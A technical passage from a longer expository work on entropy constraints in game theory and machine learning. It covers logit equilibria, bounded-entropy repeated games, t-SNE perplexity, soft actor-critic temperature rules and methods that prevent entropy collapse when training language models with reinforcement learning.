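If we fix each player's βᵢ instead of their entropy, the same Gibbs responses define a logit equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) as a special case of quantal response equilibrium, and proved that quantal response equilibria exist.

A logit equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes T times their own entropy. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this definition to limit how far a logit equilibrium can be from an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A player with n options who switches to the best one gains at most T ln n, because the switch can't raise the modified payoff and lowers the entropy term by at most T ln n. In the game above, with β = 4.5 for both players, neither could gain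 more than 0.154 by switching.

An equilibrium under floors can coincide with a Nash equilibrium, but in this game no logit equilibrium at a positive temperature does, because Row always plays Up more than half the time and Column always plays Left more than 10% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey show that as the temperature falls to zero, logit equilibria approach only some of the Nash equilibria. For example, a player with two identical options can mix them in any proportion in a Nash equilibrium, but the logit rule always gives them equal probabilities. In most games, a path of logit equilibria also leads from β = 0, where everyone plays uniformly, to a single Nash equilibrium. Stahl's entropic equilibria, which are based on control costs, also always exist and are all trembling-hand perfect, meaning they can withstand small mistakes by the players.

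The players need not share a temperature. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), which reports the experiment, finds a significantly better fit when players can differ in precision. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives a leader and a follower separate temperatures in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's ordinary value is recovered when the follower's temperature goes to zero first and then the leader's.

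### Fixing expected payoffs

In *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2012) derive logit equilibrium by fixing each player's expected payoff. They first imagine that a machine, rather than other people, generates the opponents' moves. The player earns an expected payoff of K, which may be below the maximum. An observer who knows only this should expect the player's moves to follow the distribution with the greatest entropy at that payoff, which is a Gibbs response. They then assume that the player would respond in the same way to human opponents who moved with the same probabilities, and apply the argument to every player at once.

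This derivation concerns the observer's prediction, not the players' psychology. Wolpert and colleagues add that if a more concentrated distribution takes more effort to compute, one can also interpret the result as players limiting their effort while still reaching a target payoff.

Fixing payoffs gives a weaker guarantee of existence than fixing entropies. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that a logit equilibrium exists for any chosen values of β, but some combinations of payoffs are impossible. In the game above, Column can earn 0.9 only if Up–Left and Down–Right together have a probability of at most 0.1. Row then earns at most 0.9, so Row cannot earn 2 while Column earns 0.9. An entropy floor avoids this problem because a player can meet it whatever the others do.

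The observer also has to decide whether to predict the players one at a time or together. Wolpert shows that maximising the entropy of everyone's play at once, with all the expected losses fixed, leads to a different rule, in which each player responds to a weighted sum of everyone's losses, as if they were all on one team. This rule reflects what the observer knows about the whole group, not whether the players care about one another.

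*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) also predicts joint play, but limits how much each player could gain by switching away from each of its actions. Among the joint distributions that meet these limits, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, and the players' actions may be correlated. This distribution always exists because every Nash equilibrium meets the limits. It is also unique, because the permitted distributions form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave. A game can, however, have several logit equilibria.

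Wolpert and colleagues use these multiple equilibria to show how a temporary tax could have a lasting effect. Suppose two players each get 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. With β = 5, one logit equilibrium has each player choosing B 99.2% of the time. A 30% tax on payoffs is equivalent to lowering β to 3.5, where the only logit equilibrium has both players choosing A almost always. If the players adjust gradually, they keep choosing A after the tax ends. This result depends on the players having fixed temperatures. A proportional tax would not affect players with entropy floors, because their choices don't depend on the scale of the payoffs.

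### When randomness is scarce

An upper limit on entropy models players who cannot randomise freely. Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, notes that true randomness can be scarce or costly and that people struggle to produce random sequences. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Bob pays Alice 1 if the choices match. With unlimited randomness, Alice can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin.

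Suppose Alice may use at most half a bit of entropy, while Bob can randomise freely. The most balanced distribution Alice can use gives one side a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. If Bob knows these probabilities, he chooses the side that Alice chooses less often, so she wins with probability 0.11.

This one-round game has no equilibrium. If Bob favours one side, Alice should always choose that side, and Bob should then switch to the other. If Bob plays both sides equally, any distribution Alice can use still favours one side, so Bob would do better by always choosing the other. The proof that an equilibrium exists under entropy floors doesn't apply, because the distributions with entropy below a ceiling don't form a convex set.

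The same problem can arise when players are penalised for using randomness. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023) reviews earlier work showing that whether an equilibrium exists depends on the players' ability to randomise, and that one always exists if there is no such penalty.

Even without an equilibrium, we can define U(h) as the largest expected payoff that Alice can secure in one round with at most h bits of entropy, whatever Bob does. In matching pennies, U(0) = 0, U(0.5) = 0.11 and U(1) = 0.5.

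For larger games, U can be hard to compute. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, consider the inverse problem of finding the least entropy that guarantees a given payoff. The distributions that guarantee the payoff form a region with flat sides, and because entropy is concave, it is lowest at a corner of that region. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of options, and minimising entropy under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. By contrast, finding the best response under an entropy floor needs only a search over β.

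### The value of a long game

Alice can do better over many rounds if the ceiling applies to average entropy per round. With an average of half a bit, she can toss a fair coin in half the rounds and always choose heads in the others. Her expected payoff is 0.5 in each coin round and may be zero in the others, so she averages at least 0.25, more than twice what she could guarantee by using half a bit in every round.

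Neyman and Okada prove in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (2000) that Alice can't do better in the long run. For any two-player zero-sum game, the long-run value is the concave envelope of U, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below U. In matching pennies, U bends upwards between 0 and 1 bit, so the envelope is the straight line h/2.

Alice can reach any point on the envelope by dividing the rounds between two distributions whose one-round guarantees lie on it. Because each distribution must be used for a whole number of rounds, the guarantee over n rounds may fall below the envelope by at most (U_max − U(0))/n, where U_max is Alice's guarantee with unlimited randomness. In matching pennies the shortfall is at most 0.5/n.

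To show that Alice can't exceed the envelope, let Bob know Alice's strategy and respond as follows:

1. In each round, Bob works out Alice's probabilities given the play so far and chooses the best reply to them. If those probabilities have entropy k, Alice's expected payoff in that round is at most U(k), and so at most the envelope at k.
2. Because the envelope is concave, the average of its values over all rounds and histories is at most its value at the average entropy.
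3. By the rule for choices made in stages, the entropies of the rounds, averaged over histories, add up to the entropy of the whole record of play. The ceiling limits this total to nh, so the average per round is at most h.

Alice's average payoff is therefore at most the envelope at h.

A player with limited entropy can sometimes do better by randomising partially than by randomising fully in some rounds and not at all in others. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Choosing all three moves with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 0 and needs 1.585 bits per round, while a predictable move needs no entropy but guarantees only −1. Playing rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third needs 0.918 bits and guarantees −1/3. Mixing fully random and predictable rounds with the same average entropy guarantees only about −0.42. The table compares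 three plans that use an average of one bit per round.

| Plan | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|
| A fair coin between rock and paper in every round | −0.50 |
| All three equally in 63% of rounds, a fixed choice in the rest | −0.37 |
| Rock 2/3 and scissors 1/3 in 88% of rounds, all three equally in the rest | −0.29 |

The entropy ceiling in this theorem is an average over possible histories, so it doesn't necessarily limit the randomness used in a particular game. Neyman and Okada describe a player who has a small probability of starting to toss coins, and who then tosses one in every later round. With a 1% probability and 1,000 rounds, the play has an entropy of only about 10 bits, but the player needs 999 fair coin tosses in one game out of a hundred. The optimal plans above don't have this problem, because the amount of randomness in each round doesn't depend on what has happened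 before.

### Playing with a biased coin

In the plans so far, Alice can generate any distribution within the budget. In *How to play with a biased coin?*, Gossner and Vieille give the player only a fixed source of randomness, such as one toss of a biased coin before each round. They prove that the long-run value depends only on the entropy of the source and is again the envelope of U. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time has half a bit of entropy, so in matching pennies Alice can get arbitrarily close to an average of 0.25.

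Using each toss directly would guarantee only 0.11, so Alice has to convert biased tosses into fair bits. John von Neumann's method tosses the coin twice, counts heads then tails as 0 and tails then heads as 1, and ignores the other results. With this coin, it produces about one fair bit for every ten tosses and would guarantee only 0.049 per round, less than using the tosses directly.

Alice wastes less randomness when she uses longer blocks. In Gossner and Vieille's proof, she divides the game into blocks of L rounds, and in each block uses the tosses recorded during the previous one. Valizadeh and Gohari keep these blocks but simplify the proof with standard results from information theory on simulating one random source from another. Shannon's result on long records implies that L tosses have about 2^(L/2) typical outcomes of roughly similar probability, enough to give her almost L/2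 nearly fair bits. The error shrinks as L grows, and so does its effect on her average payoff. Alice has no saved tosses in the first block, but this matters little in a long game.

The method still works if Bob sees some of the tosses, even if Alice doesn't know which ones. Valizadeh and Gohari prove that what she can guarantee then depends on the entropy that remains given what Bob has seen. If Bob sees each toss with probability 0.2, Alice's half-bit coin has 0.4 bits of secret entropy per round and guarantees an average of 0.20.

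A follow-up, *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2019), studies approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. In one example, the players repeat matching pennies and Alice is limited to half a bit of entropy per round. She can answer any strategy of Bob's with a predictable one that wins at least half the time, while Bob can hold any strategy she is permitted to a win rate of at most 0.25. So for any pair of strategies, the gains the two could make by deviating add up to at least 0.25 and can't both be small.

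Some repeated games need very little randomness. Arthaud proves that the total required either stays bounded as the number of rounds grows or increases in proportion to it. Repeated matching pennies needs n random bits from each player for n rounds. The total also grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the game with the prize of 9, which doesn't meet Arthaud's conditions for a bounded total. That game has no equilibrium without randomisation, because neither player can then keep the other's payoff below 1 per round, and no sequence of outcomes gives both players an average of at least 1. In games with bounded randomness, the players can instead follow a fixed sequence of moves and punish anyone who departs from it.

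### An imaginary adversary

A real opponent gives a player a reason to be unpredictable, and an agent acting alone under an entropy penalty behaves as if it had an opponent too. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove this by writing the penalty as the result of a maximisation. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, states the result in terms of losses.

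With a reference distribution q and temperature T = 1/β, the relative-entropy penalty is

T·KL(p‖q) = max over C of [Σ pᵢCᵢ − T Σ qᵢ(exp(βCᵢ) − 1)]

Here Cᵢ is the amount that an adversary adds to the loss of option i. The second sum is the adversary's penalty, which grows exponentially with the amount added. Setting the derivative with respect to Cᵢ to zero gives pᵢ = qᵢ exp(βCᵢ), so the adversary's best choice is

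Cᵢ = T ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

With this choice the second sum is zero, because both p and q add to one, and the first sum equals the relative-entropy penalty. Adding the expected loss to both sides turns the agent's problem into a game:

min over p, max over C of [Σ pᵢ(ℓᵢ + Cᵢ) − T Σ qᵢ(exp(βCᵢ) − 1)]

The adversary adds most to the options that the agent favours most strongly compared with the reference distribution. At the solution pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−βℓᵢ)/Z_q, so

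ℓᵢ + Cᵢ = −T ln Z_q

The right side is the same for every option, so the adversary leaves the agent indifferent among them. Ortega and Lee explain that the agent uses every option because the adversary could lower the loss of any unused option without limit, and the agent would then want to use it.

For the commuter with one bit of entropy, T = 0.754 and q is uniform. The adversary adds 0.61 minutes to the quickest route and takes 0.39 and 1.39 minutes off the other two, so every route has a loss of 0.61 minutes. The adversary needs the reductions to offset its penalty for slowing the quickest route.

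Ortega interprets the information penalty as the price of insurance. The agent's distribution limits its expected loss against every set of changes whose penalty is no greater than the adversary's penalty at the solution. Here that penalty is zero. The table gives the worst case under such changes for four of the commuter's distributions.

| Probabilities of the routes with losses 0, 1 and 2 | Expected loss without changes | T × KL(p‖q) | Worst-case expected loss |
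|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.500 | 0.306 | 0.806 |
| 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The Gibbs distribution has the lowest worst-case loss. Always taking the quickest route exposes the commuter to a large delay on that route, while using all three routes equally removes that risk but loses a minute on average. The guarantee holds only for this set of changes. An adversary who could add ten minutes to every route would raise the expected loss of each of the four distributions by ten minutes.

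This equivalence doesn't explain why an agent should use Shannon's entropy, because other convex penalties also correspond to an adversary. Ortega and Lee apply the same method to power functions and to the quadratic risk penalty used in portfolio theory, and Ortega extends it to f-divergences. The adversary makes the agent indifferent only among the options it uses. For example, under the quadratic penalty for which the commuter never takes the slowest route, the adversary's changes give both routes in use a loss of 0.83 minutes and the unused route a loss of 1.33. Choosing Shannon's entropy means assuming that the adversary's penalty is exponential, which needs as much justification as the original entropy penalty.

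### Maximum entropy as a minimax strategy

An older result connects entropy to a different game, in which a forecaster predicts an outcome instead of choosing one. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) traces the result back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979. The forecaster reports a distribution r, nature draws an outcome x from some distribution p, and the forecaster's loss is −ln r(x). The forecaster knows only that p belongs to a certain set of distributions.

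Suppose this set contains every distribution with the same average, such as the commuter's 0.304 minutes a day. The colleague who knows only that average can report the Gibbs distribution g that matches it. Since −ln gᵢ = βℓᵢ + ln Z, the colleague's expected log loss under any p in the set is

Σ pᵢ(−ln gᵢ) = β × 0.304 + ln Z = H(g) = 0.693 nats

Reporting g gives an expected log loss of H(g) whichever distribution the commuter uses. By Gibbs' inequality, any other report has a higher expected log loss if the commuter uses g. Reporting g, the maximum-entropy distribution, therefore minimises the worst-case expected log loss. If the colleague reported probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, the expected log loss would be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.86 nats, depending on how the commuter chose.

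Grünwald and Dawid show that the result holds under very general conditions when the set of possible distributions is closed and convex. They also extend it to other loss functions, each with its own version of entropy. Shannon's entropy applies when the forecaster's loss is logarithmic, as in data compression and some kinds of gambling.

In the adversarial version of the commuter's problem, the commuter chooses the routes and the adversary changes the delays. In the forecasting game, the colleague uses the commuter's delays only to determine which distributions are possible, and the colleague's loss depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The minimax result therefore supports the colleague's maximum-entropy estimate, but it gives the commuter no reason to choose routes at random.

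The foundations of maximum entropy are disputed even when it is used as a rule for forecasting. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should maximise entropy, and point out that minimax methods have their own problems. They also note that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, as can their more general version.

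## Entropy constraints in machine learning

Engineers who build learning algorithms often impose an entropy constraint themselves, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. Programs that draw maps of complex data minimise expected loss under this constraint exactly, once for each data point. Reinforcement learning programs can only approximate the solution, because they have to estimate the losses while their own behaviour keeps changing.

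### Neighbours with a fixed perplexity

A dataset may describe each item by thousands of numbers, such as the activity of every gene in a cell. The popular method t-SNE draws such data as a flat map with similar items close together. It first gives each point a set of weights over the other points, which fall exponentially with squared distance and add to one. The user sets their perplexity, the exponential of their entropy in nats:

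perplexity = e^H

Equal weights on 30 neighbours have a perplexity of 30, so perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours. The commuter's one-bit distribution has a perplexity of 2, although it uses three routes. For each point, the program searches for the temperature that gives the chosen perplexity.

Van Assel and colleagues showed that this recipe solves an optimisation problem. Let Cᵢⱼ be the squared distance between points i and j, Pᵢⱼ the weight that point i gives to point j, and ξ the perplexity. Apart from the exception for ties described earlier, the calibrated weights are the only solution to

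minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ subject to H(Pᵢ) ≥ ln ξ for every point i

where Pᵢ is the full set of weights for point i. The total distance is a sum with one term per point, and no constraint links two points, so the problem splits into separate copies of the commuter's problem. As before, the solution to each copy is a Gibbs distribution with entropy exactly at the floor. Its multiplier Tᵢ, the temperature that t-SNE searches for, is the price of entropy at that point.

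These weights are not symmetric. An isolated point may give a large weight to the edge of a distant cluster, while the points in that cluster give it almost none. t-SNE averages the two weights for each pair, after which the entropies no longer match the target. Van Assel and colleagues instead add symmetry as a constraint and keep the floors. When all the multipliers are positive, the solution is

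Pᵢⱼ = exp((λᵢ + λⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ)/(Tᵢ + Tⱼ))

where the numbers λᵢ make each point's weights add to one. They prove that at least n − 1 of the n points have exactly the required entropy, and in practice all n did. In a clustering test on 12 genetic datasets, these weights gave the best result or tied for it on eight. Their mapping method, t-SNEkhorn, separated known classes better than t-SNE and the rival method UMAP on 15 of 16 datasets, though it also changes how the program measures closeness on the map, so the entropy floors can't take all the credit.

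### One floor per point or one for all

Entropic optimal transport adds an entropy term, weighted by a single temperature, to keep the matching between two distributions spread out. Van Assel and colleagues show that, in the symmetric case, this is equivalent to imposing a single lower bound on the total entropy of all the points.

An example with two points and no symmetry requirement shows the difference. The first point is in a crowded region and has options at squared distances of 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is the point itself. The second is in a sparse region and has options at squared distances of 0, 2 and 4.

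| Constraint | Temperatures | Entropies (bits) | Total expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bit for each point | 0.75 and 1.51 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.913 |
| At least two bits in total | 1.12 for both | 1.26 and 0.74 | 0.842 |

A floor on the total entropy gives a lower expected distance than separate floors because more of the entropy can come from the crowded point, where raising it adds less distance. But it leaves the sparse point with only 1.67 effective neighbours, against 2.40 for the crowded one, and this can distort a map. Van Assel and colleagues found that, on artificial data with three clusters of different densities, the total floor broke the data into many unwanted clusters, while separate floors recovered the three.

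### Soft actor-critic and its temperature rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent observes the state fully, some deterministic policy earns the highest expected total reward, but an agent that is still learning has to try other actions.

The first version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2018, encouraged variety by adding entropy to the reward at a fixed temperature. Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint:

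maximise expected total reward, subject to average entropy ≥ h at every time step

The average runs over the states that the agent visits. The algorithm then repeats three steps. A neural network called the critic updates its estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward and entropy bonuses that follow action a in state s. The policy moves towards the Gibbs distribution proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). Finally, the temperature changes according to

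T ← T − λ(H − h)

where H is the policy's current average entropy and λ is a step size. T is the multiplier, or dual variable, on the entropy constraint. The best multiplier minimises T(H − h) when the policy is optimal, and the derivative of this expression with respect to T, holding the policy fixed, is H − h. The temperature therefore rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is too random.

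For example, suppose the commuter starts at T = 1 with an entropy floor of one bit and λ = 1. The entropy is 0.832 nats, which is 0.139 above the floor, so T falls to 0.861. The next two steps lower T to 0.791 and 0.765, approaching the correct value of 0.754. This calculation assumes that the commuter finds the best distribution after every change in T, whereas soft actor-critic adjusts its networks slightly each time. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theory for such shortcuts assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but report that the method works in practice.

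"Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications" (2018) sets a minimum entropy for the policy instead of a fixed temperature, because the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. Rewards differ between tasks and grow as the policy improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. With a minimum entropy, multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the best policy. In simulated control tasks, adjusting the temperature automatically to maintain this minimum performed well without the separate tuning that a fixed temperature needed for each task. Using this method, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

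The engineer still has to choose h. The usual default is minus the number of action dimensions, so the target for a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions is −17 nats. The target can be negative because the actions are continuous. This default is a rule of thumb, and there is nothing in the constraint to show why it should suit a particular task.

*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) identifies a term missing from the derivation. The Lagrangian adds T(H − h) at each future step, but the critic counts only TH. The paper argues that leaving out −Th causes too much exploration when h is positive and too little when it is negative. However, if all episodes have the same length and T is constant, the missing term changes the value of every action equally, so it does not affect the best policy. It can matter when some actions end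 an episode early, as when a robot falls over. The paper's experimental evidence is a comparison on one pendulum task with a single random seed.

### Average entropy and entropy in every state

Haarnoja and colleagues considered fixing the entropy in every state but rejected the idea. They wanted the agent to explore where the best action is uncertain and to act more predictably where one action is clearly better.

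Suppose the commuter faces delays of 0, 1 and 2 minutes on ordinary days and 0, 2 and 4 minutes on days with roadworks, which are equally common. If the entropy must be at least one bit every day, the average loss is 0.456 minutes. If the entropy only has to average at least one bit across days, the commuter randomises more on ordinary days (1.26 bits) and less during roadworks (0.74 bits), and the average loss falls to 0.421 minutes.

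A floor on average entropy does not guarantee a minimum entropy in any particular state, so the agent may be almost perfectly predictable in the states where mistakes do the most harm. This is usually desirable in a robot, but it would be a weakness in an agent whose opponent can see the state and exploit predictable behaviour.

### An entropy budget for a whole trajectory

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, apply the constraint to the agent's whole future trajectory. Soft actor-critic constrains the average entropy over states, so their claim that earlier methods impose the same entropy target in every state is inaccurate for that method. However, its temperature rule does ignore how much entropy the agent will have later.

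Their method uses two critics. One estimates future reward and the other, Qₑ, estimates future entropy, discounting each later step by a further factor of γ. In soft actor-critic, one critic estimates reward plus T times entropy, so each change in T makes its previous estimates out of date. With separate critics, T affects only how the policy combines them. The temperature rule becomes

T ← T − λ(H + Qₑ − B)

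where the budget B is ρh/(1 − γ). The division by 1 − γ converts a target for one step into a target for a discounted sum. The scaling factor ρ adjusts the budget, and because h is negative, a larger ρ means less entropy.

Zhan and colleagues built this method into an existing algorithm, DSAC-T, and called the result DSAC-E. They tested it on eight simulated control tasks with five runs each. DSAC-E had the highest average return on seven and tied on the eighth, a double pendulum that several algorithms had already mastered.

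| Task | DSAC-E | Best earlier method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,542 | 10,829 | 15.8% |
| Ant | 8,640 | 7,086 | 21.9% |
| Walker | 7,780 | 6,424 | 21.1% |
| Hopper | 3,901 | 3,660 | 6.6% |

The improvement on the hopper task is smaller than the variation between runs. On the humanoid and walker tasks, DSAC-E also had an advantage unrelated to the new constraint, because it used a lower entropy target (ρ = 20) than DSAC-T, which kept its usual target, equivalent to ρ = 1. A further test on the humanoid task introduced the changes one at a time. Lowering the target raised DSAC-T's return from 10,829 to 11,455. Separating the critics then raised it to 11,786, and adding the trajectory constraint raised it to 12,542. The constraint therefore accounts for 756 of the 1,713 points gained, and the lower target for 626.

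Zhan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on return that rises as the entropy budget falls. This is the tangent bound on the loss–entropy frontier, written in terms of reward. It limits the possible gain from a smaller budget but does not guarantee that an algorithm will achieve any of it. In their humanoid tests, returns rose as ρ increased from 1 to 20 and fell at 30, probably because the agent then explored too little.

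### Why language models lose entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers often train models on mathematics and coding problems by rewarding answers that a program can verify. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes tokens more likely if they appear in answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they appear in answers with a negative advantage.

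During this training, the average entropy of the next token often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The objective doesn't require this, because all correct answers have the same reward and a model could spread its probability over them without losing reward.

The collapse occurs because training favours whichever of several equally good answers is already more probable. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two correct answers and 0.1 to a wrong one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.9. For a simple softmax model, a gradient step changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The three scores therefore change in the ratio 0.06 : 0.03 : −0.09. The more probable correct answer's score rises twice as much as the other's, so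 the gap between them widens.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that, to a first approximation, entropy falls when tokens that are already likely tend to have positive advantages. This is common because a well-trained model tends to favour correct answers. In their experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy.

Another cause of falling entropy is clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can change while the algorithm reuses a batch of answers. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012, so rare tokens gain little from a single batch. A variant called Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain more and usually preserves entropy.

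Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed this rounding and trained in a more precise number format, entropy rose in a setting where it had collapsed. The software, rather than the algorithm, may therefore have caused some reported entropy collapses.

### Steering entropy towards a target

The simplest remedy for entropy collapse is to add T times the entropy to the reward, with T fixed. This is the fixed-temperature problem again, so T is still hard to choose. *STARE* (2026) describes such bonuses as highly sensitive to their coefficient, and notes that generating answers at a higher temperature only delays the collapse.

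Some methods therefore adjust the coefficient during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, test a rule called adaptive entropy regularisation, which has a target δ and a step size b:

- If entropy is below δ, use c as the coefficient, then raise c by b.
- Otherwise, use no entropy bonus and lower c by b.

This resembles soft actor-critic's rule, but the step doesn't depend on how far the entropy is from the target, and the bonus disappears as soon as the entropy reaches δ. When the entropy floor binds, the correct multiplier is positive when the entropy equals δ, so this rule can't settle there and switches the bonus on and off around it.

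Petrenko and colleagues try to hold entropy at its initial level, which is closer to an equality constraint than a floor. Their method REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. It doubles this correction when entropy is too low, halves it when entropy is too high, and can reverse it. One version is exactly equivalent to an entropy bonus whose coefficient varies between states. This version needs only the log-probability of the chosen token, whereas computing entropy directly requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The version they tested, REPO-R, is an approximation that scales the correction by the size of the advantage. Another of their methods, ADAPO, raises or lowers the upper clipping limit by 5% at a time.

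Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, propose a method called OPEFO, which has no target level. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the increases add up to U and the decreases to D, it computes

λ = (D − U)/(D + U)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. With U = 1 and D = 3, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero.

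| Method | What it adjusts | Entropy target | Relation to the optimisation problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | Nothing | None | Fixed-temperature problem |
| Adaptive entropy regularisation | Coefficient of the bonus | A chosen minimum | Approximates an entropy floor |
| REPO-R | Correction to advantages | Initial level | Heuristic derived from an entropy bonus |
| ADAPO | Upper clipping limit | Initial level | Heuristic |
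| Positive-advantage reweighting | Weight on tokens with positive advantages | A chosen level | Heuristic |
| Clip-Higher | Nothing | None | Heuristic |
| OPEFO | Balance between updates | None | Heuristic |

The heuristics can keep entropy high, but nothing guarantees that the resulting policy earns the highest reward possible at that entropy. Even the methods based on an entropy bonus lack this guarantee, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

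All of these methods also control average entropy over tokens, which a model can raise to its target through variation that has no value, such as choosing at random between synonyms, without exploring new solutions. The commuter can likewise meet an entropy floor without extra delay by choosing at random between tied routes. *PAEC* (2026) criticises existing methods for not deciding where the entropy should go. Wrong answers add entropy too, so *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measures entropy only over answers that a checker has accepted.

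### Comparisons on reasoning tasks

Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and two others, for coding and following instructions. The model answered every question 64 times. Before training, its token entropy averaged 0.366 on a sample of training problems.

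| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy in mathematics | Mathematics problems solved at least once | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 21.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 18.6% |
| Adaptive regularisation, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 19.2% |
| Adaptive regularisation, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 18.0% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 19.4% |
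| Entropy-based advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% |

The best method improved average accuracy in mathematics by less than one percentage point over GRPO, and every alternative in the table did worse than GRPO on the other tasks. The entropy-based advantage, which gives extra credit to uncertain tokens, came second in mathematics although its entropy collapsed completely. But the methods that preserved entropy solved 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points more of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Preserving entropy also reduced overconfidence, since models whose entropy collapsed gave high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones.

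Xu and colleagues found larger differences on six mathematics benchmarks. They tested standard GRPO, which updates the model eight times per batch, and a version that updates it once. Clip-Cov limits updates for tokens whose probability and advantage are strongly related.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 44.8% |
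| Fixed entropy bonus | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 51.9% |

(For Clip-Cov on the smaller model, Xu and colleagues print an average of 48.9%, but their six scores average 50.3%.)

On the larger model, OPEFO beats standard GRPO by 6.9 points, but 4.6 of these come from updating once per batch, which doesn't prevent entropy collapse. Balancing the updates adds the other 2.3. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates all the scores.

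The fixed bonus illustrates the risk of treating entropy as a goal in itself. After about 400 training steps, the model's entropy grew out of control. On the four benchmarks where Xu and colleagues counted problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, the fixed bonus did worse than every other method, including those whose entropy had collapsed. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that entropy doesn't directly show whether repeated attempts will find a correct answer.

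Petrenko and colleagues report stronger benefits on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. REPO-R and ADAPO outperformed the methods they build on, GRPO and DAPO. Preserving entropy also helped when the researchers trained a model on mathematics and AppWorld one after the other, in either order. Models trained first with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with REPO-R kept improving. But the highest AppWorld scores, 79% on normal tasks and 71% on harder ones, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained without explicit entropy control. Its training used each batch only once and the more precise number format.

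Entropy control seems most useful when a model has to discover new behaviour or will need further training. Its effect on average accuracy in mathematics is small, and much of the apparent benefit may come from avoiding repeated updates and rounding errors. These experiments used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

### Staying close to the starting model

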